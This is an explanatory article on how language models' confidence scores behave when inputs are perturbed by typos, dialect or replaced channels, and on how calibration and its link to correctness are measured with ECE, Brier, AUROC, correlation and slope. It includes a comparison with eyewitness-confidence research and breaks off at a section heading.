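# Language model confidence under input perturbation: whether it stays calibrated, and how to measure its link to correctness

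## What are confidence, calibration and input perturbation?

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Software can use this number to decide which answers to act on and which to pass to a person. Most test questions use clean spelling and standard language, but real users often drop letters, write in dialect, ask about untested subjects and phrase the same request in different ways. A model that is calibrated on clean test questions may not be calibrated on these inputs.

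A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the correct answer. For example, misspellings might turn the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" into "Wich plnaet has the shortset yaer?" If the options are (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth, Mercury is correct for both versions. The table gives made-up probabilities for the clean question and for three ways a model might react to the misspelled one.

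| Input | A | B | C | D | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | B, correct | 0.90 |
| Misspelled: same answer, less confidence | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.04 | B, correct | 0.62 |
| Misspelled: new answer, less confidence | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | A, wrong | 0.52 |
| Misspelled: new answer, same confidence | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | A, wrong | 0.90 |

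So the answer and the confidence can change separately. A test that only counts correct answers won't detect the drop in confidence from 0.90 to 0.62. The last row is the most worrying because the model gives a wrong answer with the same 0.90 confidence it had in the correct one.

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French test questions and added keyboard typos. One question was to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B, an open model, chose the correct answer, 300, when few accents were missing, but switched to a wrong option when more were removed. The probability of the correct option changed before the model switched.

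### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Token-probability confidence uses these directly. Yu and colleagues end their prompt with the French for "The correct option is (" and score each valid continuation, such as "A)" or "B)", by the average log-probability of its tokens, s. They then turn the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over the valid options:

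p(y) = exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The option with the highest p is the answer, and that p is its confidence. Because the sum includes only valid options, this confidence can be much higher than the option's raw probability. Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the raw probabilities of the options add up to at most 1, and the remainder belongs to any other text the model might have written. If B has a raw probability of 0.45 and the other three options total 0.05, rescaling raises B to 0.90, even though half of the model's probability was on text that wasn't one of the options.

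The method is harder to apply to open questions. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that it is unclear how to turn the token probabilities of one phrasing into confidence in the meaning. One workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as its confidence.

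Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers can still measure the probability of the final answer letter, as Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) do in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, but that probability now depends on the reasoning as well as the question. If the reasoning ends by naming B, the model is almost certain to answer B. Müller and colleagues found that the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one option early, after which nearly all the probability is on that option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weigh several options in their written reasoning, and their probabilities stay spread out. Any explanation for this difference is a guess so far, because the training details are not public.

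Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase in which the model states how sure it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates numeric confidence ("90 percent") from linguistic confidence, which a reader infers from hedges. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before any reasoning from confidence stated afterwards. The first estimates whether the model will solve the question, while the second estimates whether the particular answer it gave is right.

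Verbalized confidence is also coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B classified the sentiment of sentences, it gave only eight distinct confidence values across the whole test set, and more than half of its answers got exactly 95 percent. If a typo lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.93, such a coarse number will probably not change.

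Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues generate many responses to one question, use a second model to reduce each to a short answer, and count how many match. If seven of ten responses amount to "Mercury", the confidence is 0.7. This handles the Paris problem because all phrasings of one answer fall into the same group. The score's resolution depends on the number of samples. Merdjanovska and colleagues draw four, so their scores can move only in steps of 0.25.

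Decision models are the newest source of confidence scores. As Tang and Zheng (2026) define them in *Typed Decision Models*, they take a text or other data, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option and no text. TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Jev's internals are secret, but *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) presents an open equivalent built from an ordinary language model. The model reads the input once, and a small added layer maps its last internal state to one score per option. The layer starts as a copy of the part of the model that scores the letters A, B, C and so on, so before training it is equivalent to the token-probability method. Tang and Zheng reviewed the first 28 papers on decision models and found no accuracy advantage for the new output format over comparable readings of label probabilities.

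TypeSafe promises calibrated probabilities, but that promise needs testing. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared several models' relevance scores for search results with human assessors' judgements and found that none of the models, including Jev, was calibrated as delivered. Jev's "confidence" field also differs from p, the probability of the chosen option. According to Brom, it is (k·p − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. With four options, a probability of 0.70 appears as a confidence of 0.60. Both numbers rank answers identically as long as k stays the same, but calibration refers to p.

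Which of these sources a tester can use depends on access.

| Source of confidence | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities from the provider, or the model's weights |
| Likelihood of the final answer after reasoning | The same |
| Verbalized confidence | Text output only |
| Sampling agreement | Text output only, several times over |
| Decision model | Nothing further: the probabilities are the output |

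Providers often withhold token probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models over the internet in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. No service returned usable token probabilities, so they used verbalized confidence instead. The methods also differ in cost. Merdjanovska and colleagues put the cost of a verbalized number at 1.7 times that of a bare label and the cost of four samples at 4 times, while reading the token probability adds no cost. Other methods train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, which requires access to the weights.

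Published comparisons between these sources are hard to compare with each other, partly because researchers use the same label for different procedures. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes one study that uses the probability of the single token "True" for a proposed answer, and another that estimates "label probability" from ten samples because the token probabilities were unavailable. The second measure is sampling agreement by the definitions used here.

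### Calibration and ranking

Let answer i have confidence c_i, and let a_i be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration then means

P(a = 1 | c) = c for every value of c.

Brom stresses that calibration is a property of groups of answers. When a calibrated model gives answers with a confidence of 0.97, about 97 in 100 of them are correct, but the user can't tell from the confidence whether a particular answer is one of them. Calibration also depends on the population of questions, which Nakkiran and colleagues include in their formal definition. A model can be perfectly calibrated on one test set and badly calibrated on a misspelled copy of it.

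Ten invented answers are enough to show how the usual scores work.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The mean gap is the average confidence minus the accuracy:

Mean gap = (1/n) Σ c_i − (1/n) Σ a_i

Here the average confidence is 0.76 and six of ten answers are correct, so the mean gap is +0.16. A positive value means overconfidence.

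A mean can hide errors that cancel. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap in each bin, and weights it by the share of answers there:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b|

With one bin per row of the table, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20. This is larger than the mean gap because the two answers at 0.40 are underconfident, and the mean gap subtracts their underconfidence while ECE adds it. A bin with two answers can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests why ECE is biased in small samples.

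A reliability diagram plots the same information. Each bin is a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The toy set has two points below the diagonal, at (0.95, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.50), where the model is overconfident, and one above it, at (0.40, 0.50).

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

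Brier = (1/n) Σ (c_i − a_i)²

The three correct answers at 0.95 contribute 0.0025 each and the wrong one contributes 0.9025. Averaging over all ten answers gives 0.268, where 0 would be perfect. Some papers, including those by Brom and by Yu and colleagues, use a version that sums the squared differences over all the options of a question. It runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so Brier scores from different papers can differ greatly just because they use different versions.

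None of these three scores directly measures whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC does (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence and 0.5 if the two tie. Each of the three correct answers at 0.95 ties with one wrong answer and ranks above the other three, so it scores 3.5. The two correct answers at 0.75 score 2 each, and the one at 0.40 scores 0.5. The total is 15, and 15/24 = 0.625. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

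Now keep the ten answers and replace only the confidences.

| Confidence given to the same ten answers | Mean gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the toy set | +0.16 | 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.625 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 if correct, 0.90 if wrong | +0.33 | 0.39 | 0.326 | 1 |

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A constant confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated here, but it can't help pick out the answers that need checking. Assigning 0.95 to every correct answer and 0.90 to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but anyone who reads the 0.90 as a probability is badly misled, since all of those answers are wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking, and here the constant gets a better score than the original confidences, even though the original confidences rank the answers a little.

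Good ranking is enough to send the least confident tenth of answers to a reviewer, even if calibration is poor, but weighing the cost of reviews against the cost of errors requires good calibration. Brom describes the standard rule for this decision. If a review costs C_r and an unnoticed error costs C_e, the policy with the lowest expected cost accepts an answer when its confidence exceeds 1 − C_r/C_e. When an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.95, which is only right if answers given 0.95 confidence are correct 95 percent of the time.

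Confidence scores can do well on both ECE and AUROC even if they don't depend on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. A confidence score that depended only on a question's difficulty, and so was the same for correct and wrong answers to that question, reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

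### Kinds of perturbation

Surface errors, such as typos, missing accents and missing apostrophes, are the simplest kind of perturbation. A tester can control how many to add. For typos and accents, Yu and colleagues alter about 5 percent of the words in a mild version and about 10 percent in a strong one. The strong version includes every edit from the mild one. Each version of the test set, such as the clean one or the one with 10 percent typos, is called a condition.

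Changing the dialect or language can replace words and grammar throughout a text while keeping its meaning. For example, Brom runs a decision model on a data set of spoken-style requests in 52 language and country versions. Rewording the prompt means changing how the task is presented to the model, through a different instruction, layout or order of options, while keeping the content of the question and usually its spelling.

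A change of subject or difficulty is a distribution shift, meaning any difference between the inputs used to fit a model or its calibration and the inputs people use it on. Strictly speaking, it is not a perturbation, because nobody can edit a history question into a chemistry question and keep the answer. It belongs in the same discussion because it raises the same practical worry, that confidence checked on one kind of input misleads on another. But there are no pairs of original and edited questions to compare, only two different sets of questions, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference.

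The other kinds work only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, because testers grade the perturbed question with the original's answer key. If an edit changes what the question asks, a sensible answer to the new question counts as an error, and a model that rightly lowers its confidence looks faulty. This happens easily in French, where removing the apostrophe from "d'eux" (of them) produces "deux" (two). Yu and colleagues excluded such collisions, discarded typos that spelled another common word, and left numbers and formulas alone. Two language models then screened every item, and three human annotators reviewed the doubtful cases and a random sample of 210. Four of the 4,200 items needed replacing.

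This matters because the effects are small. Across the six models in that study, the strong perturbations lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. If the edits had made the answer key wrong for 2 percent of the questions, that alone could have caused the whole drop.

An edit can also leave the correct answer unchanged but destroy the information needed to reach it. Scrambling every word of the planet question doesn't make Venus correct, but no reader could be expected to get the scrambled question right. Brom states formally that no model, under any rule for accepting answers, can be more accurate than the information in the input allows. Low confidence is therefore the right response to such input.

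### Two demands on confidence

Confidence should fall when a perturbation lowers accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of clean questions and 70 percent of misspelled ones correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.80 on the clean set. If its mean confidence drops to 0.70 on the misspelled set, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy stays at zero. If mean confidence stays at 0.80, the model has become overconfident by 0.10. Across many conditions, a correlation measures whether confidence and accuracy move together, and a slope measures how much accuracy changes for a given change in confidence.

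Confidence should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Xia and colleagues score this by changing the prompt, keeping the cases where the answer still means the same, and measuring how much the confidence varies. The score is easy to compute because it needs no answer key. But a model that always gave a confidence of 0.60 would get a perfect score, even if its accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Xia and colleagues therefore also require confidence to differ between answers that differ in meaning.

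Keeping confidence stable when a question's meaning is unchanged can seem to conflict with keeping it calibrated. Say the model still answers Mercury when the planet question is misspelled, but its confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.62. The meaning is intact, so perhaps the confidence should not have changed. But if the model gets only 62 percent of such misspelled questions right, 0.62 is the calibrated value and 0.90 would be too high. Judging whether the drop is a fault therefore requires the model's accuracy over many questions with the same kind of damage, which a single pair of inputs cannot provide.

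## How is confidence plotted against accuracy, and what do the correlation and slope mean?

To see whether confidence falls along with accuracy, a tester can run the same questions through a model in several conditions and plot one point per condition, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Correlation is the usual summary, but it can be close to 1 even when the model's confidence is badly wrong, so it needs to be read together with the slope and the mean gap between confidence and accuracy.

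### Making the plot

1. Choose a set of questions with known answers and use it in every condition, so that a drop in accuracy can't come from a change of questions.
2. Perturb each question at several strengths. A stronger version should keep all the edits of the weaker one, so that the conditions differ only in the amount of damage.
3. Put every version to the model, with the same instructions and the same method of measuring confidence. For each answer, record the confidence and whether the answer was correct.
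4. For each condition, average the confidences and compute the share of correct answers.
5. Plot accuracy against mean confidence, join the points in order of strength, and add the diagonal on which the two are equal.

The tester has to decide what to do with outputs that contain no readable answer. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, leave them out when they compute accuracy. Müller and colleagues keep them for arithmetic questions and give them a confidence of 0. If a perturbation makes unreadable outputs more common, leaving them out removes different questions from each condition, which defeats the purpose of the first step.

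Two conditions are too few for a meaningful correlation. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the correlation is 1 or −1 whenever both confidence and accuracy differ between the two conditions.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same questions, first with no typos and then with four increasing amounts of typos. The models have the same accuracy as each other at every typo level. Model A's confidence is always 0.01 above its accuracy. Model B's confidence starts at 0.90 and falls by a third as much as its accuracy does. Model C's confidence stays at 0.90.

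| Typos | Accuracy | A: confidence | A: gap | B: confidence | B: gap | C: confidence | C: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Few | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.890 | 0.120 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Some | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.877 | 0.147 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Many | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.853 | 0.193 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Very many | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.827 | 0.247 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

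Let C_k be the mean confidence in condition k, A_k the accuracy, and C̄ and Ā their averages over the conditions. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (C_k − C̄)(A_k − Ā) / √[ Σ (C_k − C̄)² · Σ (A_k − Ā)² ]

and the slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = Σ (C_k − C̄)(A_k − Ā) / Σ (C_k − C̄)²

The two formulas share a numerator, and the slope equals r multiplied by the standard deviation of accuracy and divided by that of confidence.

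For model A, each deviation of accuracy from its average equals the corresponding deviation of confidence, so r and the slope are both 1. For model B, each accuracy deviation is three times the confidence deviation. On clean text, for example, accuracy is 0.092 above its average and confidence is 0.031 above its own. The slope is therefore 3, but r is still 1 because the points lie on a straight line. Model C's confidence never changes, so both formulas give zero divided by zero, and r and the slope are undefined.

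Judged by r alone, A and B are equally good, but on the most damaged text A is overconfident by 0.01 and B by about 0.25. r stays the same when a constant is added to every confidence, because the deviations from the mean don't change. It also stays the same when every confidence is multiplied by the same positive number, because the top and bottom of the formula grow or shrink equally. For example, halving all of B's confidences and adding 0.3 would leave r at 1.

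The slope and the mean gap supply what r leaves out. If accuracy falls by L along a straight line, confidence falls by L/slope, so

growth of the gap = L · (1 − 1/slope)

When accuracy falls, confidence falls by 1/slope times as much. B's slope is 3, so its confidence falls by a third as much as its accuracy. Its accuracy falls by 0.22, so the gap between the two grows by 0.147, from 0.10 to about 0.25. A slope below 1 means that confidence changes more than accuracy does. If accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.58 while confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.36, the slope would be 0.5 and the model would be underconfident by 0.22 on the most damaged text.

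The slope cannot replace the gap, though, because a model whose confidence was always 0.15 above its accuracy would also have a slope of 1, just like A. That error would be easy to correct by subtracting 0.15 in every condition. No single constant would correct B, because subtracting the 0.10 suggested by its clean results would still leave it overconfident by almost 0.15 on the most damaged text.

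### How the mean gap relates to ECE

A condition's mean gap also gives a minimum for its expected calibration error. Both average the gaps in the confidence bins, but only the mean gap keeps their signs. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|mean gap| = |Σ_b (n_b/n)(conf_b − acc_b)| ≤ Σ_b (n_b/n)|conf_b − acc_b| = ECE

ECE is at least as large as the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and the two are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. Model B's ECE on the most damaged text must therefore be at least 0.247, however its confidence varies between answers. This lower bound requires conf_b to be the average confidence in the bin, and it can fail in programs that use the bin's midpoint instead. For example, if every answer has confidence 0.99 and 95 percent are correct, the mean gap is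 0.04, but a bin from 0.90 to 1.00 has its midpoint at 0.95, so the computed ECE is zero.

When mean confidence is plotted against accuracy for each condition, a point off the diagonal proves that the model is miscalibrated, but a model can also be miscalibrated when its point lies on the diagonal. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 1.0 and gets 60 percent of them right, and gives the other half 0.6 and gets them all right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.80, so its point lies on the diagonal, but its ECE is 0.40.

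### A steep slope in real models

Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models that take video, audio and text together. Each question starts with all three channels about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and asks for a fact about it. The model has five options, including abstaining. They then replaced one, two or all three channels with material about something else. They tested 255 questions in all eight combinations of intact and replaced channels, once with real recordings and once with synthetic ones.

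This is a much cruder edit than a typo, and it meets the definition of a perturbation only when one or two channels are replaced. Human annotators judged that the original answer stays correct in nearly all of those cases. When all three channels are replaced, abstaining becomes correct in about 98 percent of cases, so the table leaves that condition out. The table shows results on the synthetic material, in percent, with slopes and correlations calculated from the published averages.

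| Model | Accuracy with 0, 1, 2 channels replaced | Mean confidence | r | Slope | Mean gap, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 96.5, 91.0, 70.5 | 99.7, 99.3, 98.5 | 0.99 | 22 | 3.2 to 28.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 87.1, 77.3, 56.6 | 93.1, 88.1, 81.0 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 6.0 to 24.4 |
| Qwen3o-Instruct | 91.0, 83.9, 63.8 | 94.9, 91.2, 86.8 | 0.98 | 3.4 | 3.9 to 23.0 |
| Qwen3o-Instruct, reasoning first | 95.3, 88.7, 67.9 | 100.0, 100.0, 100.0 | none | none | 4.7 to 32.1 |

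The first three rows are real examples of model B. Their correlations are almost identical, but with only three points that is weak evidence. Their slopes range from 2.5 to 22. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell 26 points, while its confidence fell only 1.2 points, about 5 percent as much. VITA-1.5's confidence fell about 40 percent as much as its accuracy, which still left a gap of 24 points. The last row is an example of model C. When Qwen3o-Instruct wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average confidence rounded to 100.0 percent in every condition. Al Nazi and colleagues report that six of the eight models with usable probabilities behaved roughly like this when they reasoned first.

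The confidence measures differ between models. For Gemini 2.5 and VITA-1.5, confidence is the raw probability of the answer token. For Qwen3o-Instruct, that probability is rescaled so that the probabilities of the five options sum to 1. The slopes for Gemini 2.5 and VITA-1.5 are therefore reasonable to compare with each other, but not with the slope for Qwen3o-Instruct.

The answer key is also debatable when two channels are replaced, because the three channels may then show three different things and the original answer isn't obviously correct. Gemini 2.5 abstained on 20 percent of these questions, which accounts for roughly two thirds of its errors on them, and some of those abstentions look reasonable. The evidence for overconfidence doesn't depend on these questions. With one channel replaced, the other two still agree, and Gemini's accuracy fell by 5.5 points while its confidence fell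 by 0.4, a slope of about 14.

Each "two channels replaced" figure also averages three conditions with quite different accuracies. Across the models, accuracy was 79.6 percent when only the text was intact, 68.7 percent when only the video was, and 36.4 percent when only the audio was. A plot with a separate point for each combination would show whether confidence follows those differences too.

### What one point can stand for

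In the plots discussed so far, each point represents a condition. Other published plots of confidence against accuracy use a point for each answer, confidence bin or model, and a correlation from one kind of plot is weak evidence about the others.

| One point is | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Question the plot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | Its confidence | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Do correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? |
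| A confidence bin | The bin's average or midpoint | Share of its answers that are correct | When the model gives 0.9, how often is it right? |
| A condition | Mean confidence | Accuracy | When a perturbation lowers accuracy, does confidence fall too? |
| A model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Are the more confident models more accurate? |

Model A could get its perfect line over conditions by basing its confidence only on the number of typos in the text, giving 0.81 to every answer on clean text and 0.59 to every answer on the most damaged text. Its AUROC within each condition would then be 0.5, because its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Model C could separate correct from wrong answers perfectly within each of these two conditions, even with a mean confidence of 0.90 in both. For example, it could give every correct answer 1.0, and give wrong answers 0.50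 on clean text and 0.76 on the most damaged text.

For each model and data set, Müller and colleagues compute a Pearson correlation between the midpoint of each confidence bin and the accuracy of the answers in it. They drop empty bins and weight the rest equally. Sampling agreement did well on this measure. In the calibration plots, the instruction-tuned models' verbalized confidence showed no relation to accuracy, and neither did the probability that a model assigned to "true" when asked about its own answer.

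Müller and colleagues explain that r = 1 means accuracy rises perfectly in step with confidence. That is true only in the sense that the bins lie on a rising straight line. Take 1,000 invented answers:

| Bin midpoint | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 980 | 0.70 |

The correlation over bins is 1, although the model is overconfident by 0.25 everywhere and gives 98 percent of its answers the same confidence. If every answer sits at its bin's midpoint, the correlation over single answers is only 0.10. Weighting bins equally can also make a model's correlation too low, since a bin with three answers may fall far from the line by chance and reduce r as much as a bin with hundreds. Müller and colleagues rightly show the number of answers in each bin with their calibration plots.

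Plots with one point per model are the easiest to overinterpret, because a good fit across models doesn't show how any one model will behave under perturbation. Al Nazi and colleagues give confidences on the same rescaled measure for five models. When all channels are intact, the correlation across the five is 0.86 and the slope is 0.9, so the more confident models tend to be more accurate, and differences in confidence roughly match differences in accuracy. The top model, Qwen3o-Thinking, has 99.0 percent confidence and 93.7 percent accuracy. But when two channels are replaced, its accuracy falls to 68.1 percent and its confidence only to 96.2 percent, a slope of about 9 points of accuracy per point of confidence.

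### Why single answers give low correlations

When each point is a single answer, the correlation between confidence and correctness is usually low, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Correctness can only be 0 or 1, so when a calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9, typically nine of the points lie above the diagonal and one lies far below it. This scatter lowers the correlation.

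A short derivation shows how much. Let c be the confidence in an answer, let a be its correctness, and let p be the overall accuracy. Under perfect calibration, the average of a among answers with confidence c is c itself. The mean confidence is therefore p, and the mean of c·a equals the mean of c². The covariance of the two is then

cov(c, a) = mean(c·a) − mean(c)·mean(a) = mean(c²) − mean(c)² = var(c)

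The slope of correctness on confidence is the covariance divided by the variance of confidence:

slope = var(c) / var(c) = 1

A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

r = sd(c) / √(p(1 − p))

Perfect calibration therefore makes the slope 1, but the correlation r still depends on how widely the confidences are spread. All four sets of confidences in this table are perfectly calibrated.

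| Confidences | Accuracy p | sd(c) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.85, half at 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Only 0 or 1 | Any p between 0 and 1 | √(p(1 − p)) | 1 |

Confidence can help a reviewer find errors even when its correlation with correctness is only 0.17. In the first row, 15 percent of the answers at 0.85 confidence are wrong, compared with 5 percent of those at 0.95. A reviewer who checks only the less confident half would find three quarters of the errors.

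Some researchers avoid the scatter by replacing the 0 or 1 with the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) does this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions. The models estimate their chance of success before they answer. Before any training, the correlation between the stated estimate and this graded accuracy was 0.04 on average. After training on the task, it was 0.73, but part of the increase may come from reading the estimate from a small added layer instead of from the model's words. The 0.73 can't be compared with a correlation computed from zeros and ones, because a model that estimated its graded accuracy exactly would have an r of 1 on this measure but the value given by the formula above on the usual one.

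A model can be confident on many questions it gets wrong even when confidence and accuracy correlate strongly across single questions. Yax and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 for Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions from topics outside its training set. Their plot, with accuracy on the horizontal axis, is shaped like a U. Confidence was high on questions that the model nearly always got right, lower on those in the middle, and high again on many that it nearly always got wrong, where a user most needs a warning. Confidence mainly tracked how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option, right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.94.

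### Which variable goes on the horizontal axis

The U-shaped plot has its axes the other way round from the plots described earlier. This makes no difference to r, which treats the two variables alike, but it changes the slope. Regressing confidence on correctness means dividing the same covariance by the variance of correctness:

slope of c on a = cov(c, a) / var(a)

For the calibrated model with half its answers at 0.85 confidence and half at 0.95, the slope of correctness on confidence is 1, but the slope of confidence on correctness is 0.0025/0.09 = 0.028. Because correctness has only two values, the second slope is the difference between the mean confidence of correct answers (0.903) and that of wrong ones (0.875). Reporting only these averages would make a perfectly calibrated model look almost useless.

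With confidence on the horizontal axis, the slope is how much more often an answer is right when its confidence is higher. Swapping the axes gives how much higher the confidence is when the answer is already known to be right. Both slopes are computed correctly, but confidence belongs on the horizontal axis because users see the confidence and want to know whether the answer is right.

The product of the two slopes is r². When r is 1, as it is for model B, each slope is the reciprocal of the other, so a slope of 0.33 in one paper and a slope of 3 in another may describe the same behaviour. When r is low, taking the reciprocal of one slope doesn't give the other. For the calibrated model, the second line would have a slope of 36 when drawn on the usual axes.

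### The same problem in eyewitness research

Psychologists studying eyewitnesses long argued over these statistics. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime, try to pick the culprit from a lineup, and say how sure they are. Some lineups replace the culprit with a similar-looking person. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, recount how the field first measured the link by correlating confidence with accuracy across individual witnesses. Early studies mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.20. A 1995 review by Sporer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 for witnesses who picked someone, but many later papers still cited the review as proof of a weak relationship.

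In 2005, the Supreme Court of Georgia told trial judges to stop inviting jurors to consider a witness's certainty, citing a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" with accuracy. New Jersey judges instruct jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy.

Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996 that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated, depending on how their answers are distributed over the confidence scale. They proposed plotting the share of correct identifications at each level of confidence instead. When Brewer and Wells did this in 2006, witnesses who were 0 to 20 percent confident were right 26.6 percent of the time, and those who were 90 to 100 percent confident were right 84.9 percent of the time. The correlations in the same experiment were 0.32 and 0.36. The most confident witnesses were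 somewhat overconfident, but confidence was still a useful guide to accuracy.

Wixted and Wells use 30 invented witnesses, who rate their confidence from 1 to 5, to show how averaging changes the correlation. Across individual witnesses, the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.36, so confidence explains 13 percent of the variance in correctness. When the same data are averaged at each confidence level, confidence explains 96 percent of the variance in the averages. Witnesses at level 5 are right 80 percent of the time, and those at level 1 only 33 percent. Wixted and Wells also warn against taking a high correlation to mean that confident witnesses are highly accurate, since the correlation could be perfect even if the most confident identifications were only 60 percent accurate.

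Wixted and Wells then go beyond calibration plots by changing which answers they count. Most people in a lineup are "fillers", whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler is wrong, but the police won't charge that person. Wixted and Wells therefore count only identifications of the suspect, which further raises accuracy at high confidence, from 80 to 100 percent in their invented example. Plotting a language model's answers involves a similar choice. If software already rejects answers that aren't among the valid options, a plot that includes them understates how reliable the remaining answers are.

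Their optimistic conclusion applies only under strict conditions. The lineup must contain only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and the witness must be told that the culprit may be absent. The officer running the lineup must not know who the suspect is, and must record the witness's confidence at once, because a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" can raise confidence in a mistaken identification by about one standard deviation. The results also come mostly from experiments in which half the lineups contained the culprit. When fewer do, an identification made with the same confidence is less likely to be right.

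Several researchers think that the revision has gone too far. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer, in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*, accept the strong claims for groups of identifications but argue that they may mislead when a court has to judge a single one. In the 2006 experiment, which Brewer co-authored, about 15 percent of the most confident witnesses were wrong, and a jury couldn't have used their confidence to work out which ones. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Convicting with confidence*, grant that a witness's first statement of confidence is more useful than psychologists once thought, but warn against relying on it too much. One of them, Elizabeth Loftus, says in Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* that Wixted overstates the accuracy of memory, though according to the article many researchers now agree with him. The disagreement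 is about how far accuracy measured under good conditions carries over to real cases, where the conditions are often worse. None of these objections supports the old reading of the low correlations.

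## What can make the correlation or the calibration score mislead?

The low correlations in eyewitness research came partly from the way researchers computed them, and the same can happen in tests of language models. These tests can also produce a high correlation or a large change in ECE that has little to do with the model's confidence. Most of these faults are easy to check for, and several affect the results more than a few typos in the input do.

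### A narrow range of confidence

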